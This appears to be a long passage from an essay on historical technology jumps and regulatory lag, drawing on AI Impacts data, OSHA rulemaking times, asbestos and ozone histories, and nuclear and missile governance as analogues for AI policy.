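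Grace thinks Field may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years but had little influence on the size of the jump. Any cable that worked properly would have been vastly faster than a ship, and an incomplete cable would have carried no messages, so the jump came from crossing a threshold as well as from Field's determination. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* points out that a record limited to the Atlantic leaves out technologies that only work over land, where the telegraph was already in use. Someone who followed the land telegraph and read Field's appeals to investors could have predicted the size of the jump fairly well. The date was much harder to predict because three of the five expeditions failed outright.

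Some jumps happen because a buyer wants something unusual. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired a small shell with poor accuracy and wore out its barrels quickly, but it was good enough for the German army, which wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Grace suggests that engineers could have built a gun that fired shells as high for some time before anyone had a reason to. In cases like this, the earlier record reflects what people wanted and may greatly understate what engineers could have built.

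### Faster progress after a jump

Grace noticed a link between jumps and sharp changes in growth rate in 14 of 15 trends. If the link is real, a jump may be a sign of more fast progress to come. But nobody had carefully measured the link, and Grace adds that the numbers "might be a bit off".

The figure of 14 out of 15 also calls for caution because it is the share of trends with rate changes that had a matching jump, whereas a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the chance that faster growth follows. About 20 of the 38 trends had a jump of any size, so in roughly 14 of those 20 at least one jump came with a sharp change of pace. The chance for any single jump may well be lower, because those 20 trends contain 88 jumps. The method may also produce some of the overlap between jumps and rate changes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) explains that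 the researchers start a new trend where recent readings have moved far enough from the old one, and a jump is the kind of reading that does this.

Other records suggest that the effect is real, at least for new methods. The table shows how long performance took to double before and after the change, based on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022).

| Measure | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
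|---|---|---|
| Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 300 years (sail) | about 50 years (steam), then under 20 (aircraft) |
| Telecommunications, bandwidth times distance | 6 years | 2 years (fibre optics) |
| Intensity of artificial light | about 10 years | 6 months (lasers) |

Korzekwa's explanation is that the first version of a device leaves out many improvements that are easy to find, and people learn faster once they have a working example. Computer hardware is an exception, since its progress stayed smooth through several changes in the underlying technology.

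The first version of a new technology usually works poorly, which gives institutions some time to respond if they don't dismiss it. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. The clearest exception is the atomic bomb, whose makers worked in secret with extremely scarce material and had to solve most of the practical problems before the first test.

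Korzekwa also found that experts often disagreed about which methods would work until the breakthrough came. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and doubts about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years. An agency that waits for experts to agree may therefore get no warning before the demonstration. Korzekwa drew these patterns, without a statistical test, from cases that people had suggested as possible jumps, and gives roughly even odds that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong.

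### Why many parts usually make progress smooth

The main theoretical argument against jumps applies to technologies that many people are working hard to improve. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that heavy investment splits the work into many subproblems, and that a breakthrough on one of them rarely improves the whole technology very much.

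Some subproblems are substitutes, so progress on any of them adds to the total. If 100 teams contribute equally and one team's contribution suddenly grows tenfold, the total rises by only 9%. Luck averages out as well. Suppose there are *n* contributions, each varying with standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

The average of 100 independent contributions varies only a tenth as much as a single contribution. If the contributions have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, the average varies about half as much as a single contribution, and adding more teams hardly reduces that variation.

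Other subproblems are complements, meaning the whole needs all of them. If one of ten equally long steps in a factory process becomes instantaneous, the process still takes 90% as long. Shah and colleagues add that researchers solve the easy problems first, which makes a single decisive insight harder to find later.

The argument depends on people putting serious effort into improving the measure. The Atlantic record offers weak support. It rose in small steps while shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, the unofficial title for the fastest liner, and in bigger steps later, when aircraft held the record and fewer people were trying to break it. But Grace expected trends with few parts to be jumpier than trends with many, and the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially jumpy.

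A sufficiently new approach can also replace the whole set of subproblems, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Ocean liners improved smoothly through decades of work on hulls, boilers and propellers, but an aeroplane still beat them. Averaging across subproblems also fails to smooth progress when one shared input improves all of them at once, which corresponds to a high correlation in the formula. AI that speeds up AI research could be such an input.

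*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (Park and Magee, 2016) concludes that no known results show statistically reliable jumps in performance. Park and Magee say that apparent jumps in fast-improving fields may come from missing data. That is a risk where records are sparse, but it can't explain the 1919 flight, because the records for ocean liners before it are dense. Their definition of a technological domain helps to reconcile their conclusion with the ten events. A domain is a set of devices that perform one function using one recognizable body of knowledge, so ships and aircraft belong to different domains. Each domain can improve smoothly while the record for crossing the ocean jumps when aircraft overtake ships.

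When a capability depends on several complementary parts, it can jump once the last bottleneck disappears. Aircraft speed was of no use for crossing the Atlantic until planes had enough range, and then the first crossings benefited from all the speed gained by that point. Shah and colleagues consider thresholds the most convincing argument for future jumps in AI, but they still expect little effect because other fields have thresholds too and jumps there are rare. This reasoning is sound for a technology picked at random, but it is less reassuring when an observer can name the one missing part and see it improving.

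### Unused potential and overhang

A ban can also cause unused progress to accumulate. Suppose governments stopped all work on AI capabilities for five years while computer chips kept improving. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger systems, and capabilities might jump to the level the old trend would have reached. The gap between what a technology can do after such a pause and what its improved inputs would allow is called an overhang. If overhangs are common, a pause could leave institutions with less warning than steady progress would.

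AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search of several hundred graphs for historical cases in which a technology followed a clear trend, stalled because of an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then grew rapidly back to the old trend. The search found no good example.

The closest was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime, but jet engines went to military aircraft first, and private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. The first record-breaking jet car, in 1963, began two years of extremely fast progress. That progress still fell slightly short of the old trend, and then it stopped. Few people were spending money on fast cars, and AI Impacts suspects that someone would have fitted a jet engine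 earlier if the record had mattered more.

Fibre-optic cables are a better example of a delay followed by a burst of progress. Each generation of cable usually needed one major change, but moving from the third generation to the fourth took three changes that had to work together. Progress paused until all three were ready, then caught up quickly. Because the delay came from waiting for complementary changes, this case is not evidence about bans.

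American Prohibition could test whether ending a ban produces a jump, because industry in general improved while alcohol was banned from 1920 to 1933. AI Impacts could not find comparable figures for production costs. Alcohol consumption was lower after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

The search is decent evidence that catch-up growth after a ban is not the normal outcome. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after a complete and temporary ban, because there have been so few. Governments seldom repeal a restriction entirely. American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, and the people are slow to return.

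The inputs may not keep improving at the old pace during a ban either. Makers of record-breaking cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so a halt in their sport made no difference to engine development. But AI developers are among the largest customers for advanced chips, so a ban on their work would probably slow chip development too.

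## How long institutions take to respond once warned

A watchful government could have had several years' notice of some jumps, but only about one year's notice of others. Whether that is enough depends on how fast institutions usually work. The best evidence comes from hazards that involved no jump, such as dust, solvents and badly built scaffolds, because a sudden advance can't explain the delays in responding to them. The largest set of measurements covers American workplace safety rules, which typically took almost eight years from when the agency publicly started work on them.

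### A century of warnings

The first three rows of the table come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of fourteen hazards. The agency asked specialists to date the first warnings and trace how people responded. The dates in the last row, on CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases that destroy ozone), come from *Ozone and CFC's*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Leicester. Figures in brackets are years since the first warning.

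| Hazard | First credible warning | First formal measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1896 | 1913: rules from a German medical society (17) | 1961: British legal regulations (65) |
| Benzene | 1897 | 1946: recommended American limit (49) | 1987: binding American limit of 1 part per million (90) |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931: British dust regulations (33) | 1969: revised British regulations (71) |
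| CFCs | 1974 | 1978: American ban in aerosols (4) | 1987: Montreal Protocol (13) |

Britain took decades to properly investigate the dangers of asbestos, but only about a year to regulate the dust once it had. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the last survivor of ten people in one workroom. Nobody checked the claim, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. New case reports in 1928 prompted a survey of 363 workers, published in 1930. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them, and in two thirds of those who had done the work for 20 years or more. Britain had dust regulations the next year.

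Between 1931 and 1968, the authorities brought two prosecutions under Britain's asbestos regulations. The regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although the people who installed and used asbestos faced greater danger. Britain took 32 years to recognize the danger, about one year to draft the rules, and 38 more years to revise them. It did not ban asbestos completely until 1998.

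Bartrip's *Too little too late* disputes the first of these delays. It accepts that isolated references to the danger appeared from the late 1890s, but finds no compelling medical evidence or sustained call for regulation before the late 1920s. On that view, critics who date the warning to 1898 are relying on hindsight, and Britain regulated within about three years of a warning it could act on.

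Bartrip is right that nobody could have proved the danger of asbestos in 1898. Deane wrote that only comparative death rates would be convincing, and that inspectors had no time to collect them. But evidence that an institution could have obtained also counts as a usable signal, and the government could have followed up the doctor's story in 1906. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers, who had money at stake, were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A starting date of 1918 seems hard to dispute, and the first regulations came 13 years later. Whichever date is chosen, enforcement then stayed weak for decades.

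Part of the delay in regulating radiation is easier to excuse. Lambert's *Radiation* dates the first reports of X-ray injuries to 1896, a year after the discovery of the rays. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to use smaller exposures. But there was no agreed unit of exposure until 1928, which made it hard to set a standard that every hospital could apply. The lack of a unit does not explain the next 33 years of delay. Shoe shops were still X-raying children's feet in the 1950s, and Britain had no legal regulations until 1961 and none specifically for medical uses until 1988.

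The harm from slow diseases is also unusually easy to dispute. Asbestos causes illness 10 to 40 years after exposure, so each new study reflects factory conditions from a generation earlier. Employers could reply that their factories were cleaner now, and nobody could refute them for another 20 years or more. Weapons and software usually do their harm sooner, so delays this long may be limited to hazards that take decades to cause harm. Still, the European Environment Agency concluded from its histories that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information, and that problem is not confined to slow diseases.

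### Four years to a ban, thirteen to a treaty

Governments responded relatively quickly to warnings about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, which manufacturers used as propellants in spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. According to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), the warning came with a call for a boycott. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, four years after the warning, and the European Community adopted a voluntary agreement to limit production in 1979.

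International law took longer. In 1981, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a working group to draft a convention. Twenty countries signed a framework convention in March 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. The first controls were modest, requiring a 50% reduction (UNEP, 2019). Governments tightened them at later reviews, and the Protocol has now ended almost 99% of the production and consumption of ozone-destroying substances.

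It is less clear how much the ozone hole influenced the agreement on CFCs. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and it was far more severe than anyone had predicted. UNEP says airborne studies had confirmed chlorine's role by 1987, and that this proof sped up the political process. The Open University says governments reached agreement before there was evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and that some participants in the talks thought the hole played little part. The American aerosol ban is a clearer example of acting on a theory, since it came seven years before the hole was reported.

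The Protocol took six years from the first working group and thirteen from the warning. Treaties can also take years to come into force after they are agreed. Governments agreed a United Nations convention on road traffic in November 1968, and it came into force in May 1977, eight and a half years later. Two treaties are too few to show how long the process usually takes, but they suggest that a decade between the first talks and a binding agreement would be unremarkable, even for a subject as uncontroversial as road signs and the duties of drivers.

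### Eight years for a safety rule

The data on rulemaking are much better. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that they took between 15 months and 19 years, with an average of seven years and nine months. It also lists the time for each standard, so one can count how many OSHA had finished after a given number of years.

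| Years since OSHA publicly began work | Standards finished | Share of the 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9% |
| 4 | 13 | 22% |
| 6 | 25 | 43% |
| 10 | 42 | 72% |
| 15 | 53 | 91% |
| 20 | 58 | 100% |

The median OSHA standard took 7.8 years to complete, and the middle half took between about four and eleven. If OSHA had two years' warning of a hazard and started work on the first day, it would finish a standard in time in about 9% of cases. Even 9% is too high, because it counts the fastest standard, a 15-month update of the permitted exposure limits that a court overturned.

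The count starts when OSHA announced that it was working on a standard, so it leaves out the recognition lag. It stops at publication, before any lawsuit and before employers have to comply. It also leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished, such as a rule for silica dust that staff had been working on since 1997 and had still not completed when GAO reported in 2012.

Scientific doubt is probably not the main cause of delay. The slowest standard, on scaffolds at building sites, took from 1977 to 1996, although the danger of falling from scaffolds was already well known in 1977. Safety standards like that one took eight and a half years on average. Health standards, which depend more on medical evidence, took a little over six, even though several experts had told GAO that they were harder.

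These experts and agency officials mostly blamed procedure, shifting priorities and demanding courts. OSHA has to show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard and can afford to. Staff visit workplaces to find out, but generally only where the employer lets them in. Designing an industry survey instead and getting it approved by the White House budget office takes at least a year. Staff can also lose years when the agency's leaders decide a different standard matters more.

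GAO saw no clear trend in how long OSHA took to finish a standard. The average was 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, which only partly supports Marchant's claim that legal institutions are slowing down. The number of standards OSHA finished did fall, from 24 in the 1980s and 23 in the 1990s to ten in the 2000s.

How long the benzene standard took depends on the start date. GAO counts from July 1983 to the 1987 standard, a fairly quick 4.2 years. Infante, in *Benzene*, starts in 1977, when OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 part per million to replace the existing limit of 10. The American Petroleum Institute challenged the emergency limit in court and won a stay. It then challenged the permanent version and won again, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA must first show a significant risk. OSHA took seven more years to issue a limit of 1 part per million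 that lasted. The rule took 90 years if the count starts with the first reports of poisoned workers in 1897.

Infante estimates that the ten-year delay after 1977 will eventually cause 275 extra deaths from leukaemia and multiple myeloma among American workers. Infante was also the first author of the study that prompted the emergency limit, so the estimate isn't disinterested, but it does give a figure for the harm from delay in the years that GAO's starting date leaves out.

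OSHA already had its legal authority. When an agency needs a new law first, the time it takes to write a rule is added to the time the legislature took to pass the law. *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarises a study in which the public policy scholars Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee matched almost 350 American laws from four decades with thousands of rules from the Department of the Interior. The median time from law to draft rule was just over a year when Congress gave the department a narrow instruction, and many years when it granted broad power.

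A draft rule is not yet binding, and OSHA took another three years and three months on average to turn a proposal into a final standard. Adding figures from two departments is crude, but it suggests that a narrowly written statute produces a binding rule in about four and a half years. By that measure, the American cyber-incident law that still lacked a key definition after four years is not much of an outlier.

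### Hackers, fast traders and driverless cars

Scaffolds and solvents are old technologies. For new ones, there is very little data on the time between an invention and the rules that govern it, beyond a handful of individual histories. Most research on regulatory lag concerns industries that governments already regulate heavily, and it often measures a different delay. Ippolito's 1979 study of car insurance, for example, found that price changes took 21 months in American states that regulated prices and 11 months in states that did not.

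The response to computer crime was one of the slower ones. In the mid-1960s, hobbyists learned to make free calls by manipulating the American telephone network. Congress passed its main law against computer fraud about 20 years later, in the mid-1980s. Police made few serious efforts to enforce such laws until a nationwide Secret Service operation in 1990, about 25 years after the hobbyists began.

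The delay was shorter for driverless cars. In 2005 several vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and in 2011 Nevada became the first state to pass a law on driverless cars. This preliminary law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing, but did not settle who would pay after a crash.

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, became possible in 1998 and grew dramatically from 2005. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market plunged, with the Dow Jones index down more than 9% at its lowest point that day. The Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules on 10 June, 35 days after the crash but twelve years after the technology arrived. The rules required exchanges to stop trading a covered share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five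 minutes. At first they covered only the shares of larger companies, and by the end of 2012 Congress had passed no law on high-frequency trading.

These cases were chosen because they were interesting, and their starting dates are debatable. A telephone prank in 1965, for example, may not have been a usable warning of computer crime. But the legislative lags, from six to about twenty years, are in the same range as OSHA's, and they don't suggest that governments act faster because a technology is new.

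### What makes institutions faster

The securities regulator could act within weeks because it already had the power to write trading rules and did not need Congress. But such power only helps if an agency can use it in practice. OSHA can issue emergency standards without the usual procedure, but a 2012 GAO report found that it had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too difficult to compile. It relied instead on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. That duty covers new hazards at once, but when OSHA cited a large retailer under it in 2009, a holiday crowd had already crushed a worker to death.

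An existing agency is faster still if it already has the information. Federal mine inspectors visit every American mine at least twice a year, and officials at the mine safety agency told GAO that what inspectors learn helps the agency write standards. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency said that its duty to keep reviewing air pollution limits had also helped. OSHA has no such duty and must gather the facts each time.

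Deadlines appear to help too. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Some of the difference surely comes from which standards got deadlines, because Congress sets deadlines for matters it cares about, and it exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps. Haeder and Yackee also found that deadlines and legislative hearings held before a law passed made the Interior Department more likely to respond.

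A visible disaster can lead institutions to act within months when years of evidence have not. A British committee recommended tighter asbestos controls in 1979. The government put the recommendations into effect after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman who was dying of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after working for a few months in an asbestos factory. The film added little to what the committee already knew. Some scientists criticised it as emotional, but its emotional force was presumably what prompted the government to act. Because a response to a disaster can only prevent later harm, it comes too late if the first serious event is also the worst.

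Companies can push for or against new rules. Nevada acted quickly on driverless cars because Google asked it to. The company's representative approached legislators in January 2011, and the law passed that year. American aviation companies asked for federal rules in the 1920s because they needed public confidence. In both cases, the companies wanted rules that would help a market grow. When European legislators proposed to restrict high-frequency trading, stock exchanges and the lobbyists they hired met British members of the European Parliament at least 49 times. The speed of a law that an industry requested is therefore poor evidence of how long a restriction would take.

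In 1978 tests showed that a paint stripper containing benzene could raise the level of benzene in a home's air to as much as 200 parts per million. Manufacturers voluntarily withdrew benzene from consumer products. But regulating it in workplaces, where it was a cheap and effective solvent, took another nine years of litigation and analysis.

### When waiting is the better choice

A reasonable defence of slow institutions is that early rules are often wrong. American regulators, for example, expected air bags to replace seat belts, because so few people wore belts, and required the bags to protect an unbelted adult man in a head-on crash at 30 miles an hour. The bags had to inflate with so much force that they endangered children and small adults. The traffic safety agency attributed 291 deaths to air bags between 1990 and July 2008. Meanwhile more people had started wearing belts, and air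 bags saved far fewer lives than forecast. In 1977 the agency had predicted that they would save about 9,000 lives a year, but it later counted 8,369 over 14 years.

Even so, the bags saved many more people than they killed, and the rule is hard to call hasty. The agency made its forecast in 1977, and Congress did not require air bags in all new cars until 1991. It took experience, rather than those fourteen years of argument, to correct the assumption about seat belts, and in 2000 the agency ordered gentler designs.

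Early rules can also be too weak. In 1946, American hygienists recommended a benzene limit of 100 parts per million, although doctors had reported poisonings at below 25 seven years earlier. Britain's 1969 asbestos limit ignored cancer, and a researcher later told a government committee that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level. Workers in these cases needed stricter limits, and delaying the first limits would not have helped them.

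Whether an institution later corrects its first response matters more than how quickly it responds. The Montreal Protocol began with a weak target and a schedule of reviews. By contrast, Congress told OSHA to adopt existing industry standards without the usual hearings in its first two years, but OSHA then had to use the slow procedure to update them. Hundreds of its requirements still refer to or derive from about 200 of those standards, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since.

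The asbestos, radiation and benzene histories are also a biased sample, because all three hazards turned out to be real. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most cases in its two volumes are "false negatives", in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The second volume therefore also reviews about 80 alleged false alarms. Suppose inspectors receive 100 warnings as weakly supported as Deane's, and ten of them are right. A government that always waits for firm evidence will look negligent in a book about those ten, even though waiting also spared 90 trades an unnecessary rule.

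The European histories probably exaggerate how slowly governments respond to a typical warning. GAO's figures have the opposite bias, because they include only standards that OSHA chose to work on and finished.

Waiting is also harder to defend for cheap measures than for bans. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called it ludicrous to outlaw asbestos in all circumstances, arguing that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. The journal badly underestimated the deaths, but asbestos fireproofing and brake linings did save lives, and a ban in 1906 would have been hard to justify. The government could still have found out what had happened to the other nine people in that workroom.

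Waiting is hardest to defend once most experts agree on the danger. By 1964 most of them accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimating that a ban in 1965 would have spared the country some 34,000 of the roughly 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030.

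## What happened when fast-moving technologies met institutions

An eight-year wait for a safety rule, or a thirteen-year wait for a treaty, does little damage if the technology develops even more slowly. This section compares the speed of institutions with that of six technologies that have a reputation for moving fast: nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles, powered flight, recombinant DNA, automated share trading and the editing of human embryos. Binding controls came too late in five of the six cases, but only with the atomic bomb was a capability jump clearly the reason. In most of the other cases, the capability had been growing visibly for years.

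### Most large jumps needed no response

AI Impacts' ten large robust jumps are a poor guide to what governments have had to deal with. The largest, for example, was a pyramid that represented 8,500 years of progress at the previous rate.

Four of the ten required almost nothing from any institution: the pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the 1987 superconductor. Grace mentions that a boiler explosion on the *Great Eastern*'s maiden voyage killed six people, but ordinary steamships had boilers too. The bridge is a less simple case because its designers relied on a new theory, which led them to make it much thinner for its length than other long suspension bridges and to leave out the usual trusses. It has stood ever since, but engineers applied the same theory to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which the wind tore apart in 1940.

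Governments mostly benefited from the two Atlantic cables. During the few weeks that the 1858 cable worked, Britain used it to cancel two regiments' voyage home from Canada. States did not agree on a convention to protect undersea cables until 1884, and the delay seems to have done little harm.

The Paris Gun was an emergency for Parisians, but it needed no special response because France was already at war and had an army to deal with it. The Treaty of Versailles later required Germany to hand over a complete gun, but Germany never did. The first non-stop Atlantic flight also needed no special response. Aviation needed safety rules by 1919, but mainly because of accidents at air shows.

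That leaves only nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile as jumps that forced governments to create new institutions. At the rates given earlier, a government concerned with 100 technologies should expect roughly one large jump a decade. If a fifth of those jumps mattered as much as these two, it would face a serious one about every fifty years. That fraction is very uncertain because it rests on two weapons that appeared twelve years apart, one during a world war and the other during the arms race that followed.

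Three of the six histories below involve technologies that are not on the list of ten. Each history gets two verdicts. On the loose standard, a capability came too fast if nobody had done anything to guard against the danger before the first serious harm. Voluntary measures count as guarding against it, and so does building the same weapon to deter an enemy. On the strict standard, it came too fast if no binding rule yet covered the people able to cause the harm.

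### Six years' notice of the atomic bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission by accident in Berlin. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that splitting a uranium nucleus releases energy. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We’ve Been Here Before* that by April 1939 the German education ministry had held a secret meeting on military uses and banned uranium exports, and Japan had started its own study. The recognition lag was only four months, but the governments that recognised the danger mostly responded by trying to get the weapon first.

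Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to slow the technology's development by asking colleagues to stop publishing results on fission, but some refused. He then proposed that journals register papers, to preserve authors' claims to priority, but withhold the risky ones. This too depended on goodwill. Fewer papers on fission appeared in the *Physical Review*, and the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed. He and his colleagues took this as confirmation that the Americans had found something important, and pressed Soviet officials harder.

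Six years and eight months passed between the discovery and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, but because of secrecy, very few people benefited from that warning time. As a senator, Harry Truman noticed millions of dollars going to an item called "Expediting Production" and asked the Secretary of War about it. He dropped the matter when the secretary told him it was classified, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. He learned of the bomb only after becoming president in April 1945, less than four months before he used it. The public learned of it on the day of the bombing. At its peak, the project had employed about 130,000 people and was comparable in size to the American car industry, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme.

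Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. That was quick for a law that created a new civilian agency, gave the government a monopoly on fissile material and classified whole categories of information by default. But it governed only the United States, and the greater danger was an arms race with the Soviet Union.

Several insiders had foreseen this. The physicist Niels Bohr raised it with Churchill in May 1944 and with Roosevelt that August. In September the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces what became of these warnings. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and no country could veto the punishment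 of violators. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its resources to a survey before the United States gave up much. The Soviet Union replied with a plan that required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. By December the talks had failed.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of them would not have saved it. The United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. It is therefore hard to blame the failure on the speed of the technology alone. Five more years might have produced a better draft, but would not have ended the mistrust between Stalin and Truman.

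Secrecy also distorted the next warning. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a long American monopoly, and his rules on who could discuss which subjects prevented Bush, Conant and Szilard from arguing the point properly. Secrecy affected military planning too. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, although the country had only about seven at the end of that year. The plan called for so many because the officers who wrote it did not know how many existed.

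The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did no better at judging the Soviet programme. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, goes through its estimates, which became more precise and less accurate as the analysts worked on them:

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
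| July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the latest version of a US intelligence estimate of its progress. One version, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, had called mid-1950 the earliest date that was even "remotely possible".

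The analysts had usable evidence and explained it away. Pre-war geological surveys had led them to believe that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in East Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tonnes of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tonnes a year, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments implied up to 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month, far more than the supposed reserves could support. The analysts kept their figure for the reserves and concluded that the programme was going badly. Of roughly 80 estimates that the office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

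Better intelligence collection might have helped slightly. The National Security Archive notes that the United States did not yet have a full network for detecting nuclear tests. But ordinary Americans had come closer than the experts without access to secret intelligence. In September 1945, 90% of them doubted that their country could keep the bomb to itself for long, according to polls that Zaidi and Dafoe cite. The public was not reliably more accurate, though. By October 1947, about 60% believed that Russia was already making bombs in quantity.

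International institutions arrived much later. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) puts the agency's founding more than ten years after the first proposals for control. The agency's *Statute* came into force in July 1957. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. That was more than 31 years after the discovery of fission.

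Controls that came late still had some value. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024) points out in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that only ten have ever acquired them, and that South Africa gave them up. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome caused by a breach of existing controls. Hiroshima was not a governance failure by that definition, because there were no controls to breach, so the definition is little help in judging whether controls came in time.

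The atomic bomb did not arrive too fast by the loose standard, because the United States and Britain had feared that Germany would build one and responded in time to build theirs first. It clearly did by the strict standard, since no law or treaty yet limited what its owners could do.

### Missiles that cut the warning to minutes

Germany began firing V-2 ballistic missiles at London in September 1944, so the principle was public thirteen years before the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, the R-7, in August 1957. By Grace's figures, the new missile cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Unusually for a capability, it therefore shortened the warning of later attacks. A president who learned of approaching bombers had hours to think, but missiles left barely enough time for a telephone conference.

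Most Americans took notice only when an R-7 put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in October 1957. Within ten months Congress had created NASA, and the Defense Department had set up the research agency now called DARPA. President Eisenhower had reacted earlier, giving the American missile programme the highest priority in 1955. The first American intercontinental missiles went on duty in 1959, at about the same time as the Soviet ones.

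In the late 1950s, American intelligence made the opposite mistake from the one it had made in 1949, expecting the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, using photographs from spy satellites, it estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. Institutions that have reacted late once can overreact to the next signal, and the "missile gap" helped justify an American build-up far larger than the Soviet force of the time required.

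The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to binding limits until May 1972, almost fifteen years after the R-7 test. In Moscow, they agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers for five years and to restrict missile defences. Each side already had more than a thousand launchers, and the freeze did not cover the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides went on adding warheads. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee that appeared around the time of the agreement, treated the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks.

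The limits were not permanent, either. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September, the treaty still had no replacement, and the Kremlin was complaining that negotiations should already have begun because they would take so long, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

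Nobody has fired an intercontinental missile at an enemy's city, so the relevant date is around 1960, when Soviet missiles could first threaten America. The United States had its own missiles by then, so the capability passes on the loose standard, but it fails on the strict one by about twelve years. If only actual attacks count as harm, the limits came in time, though the people who lived under the threat in the 1960s would probably disagree.

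### Twenty-two years of unregulated flying

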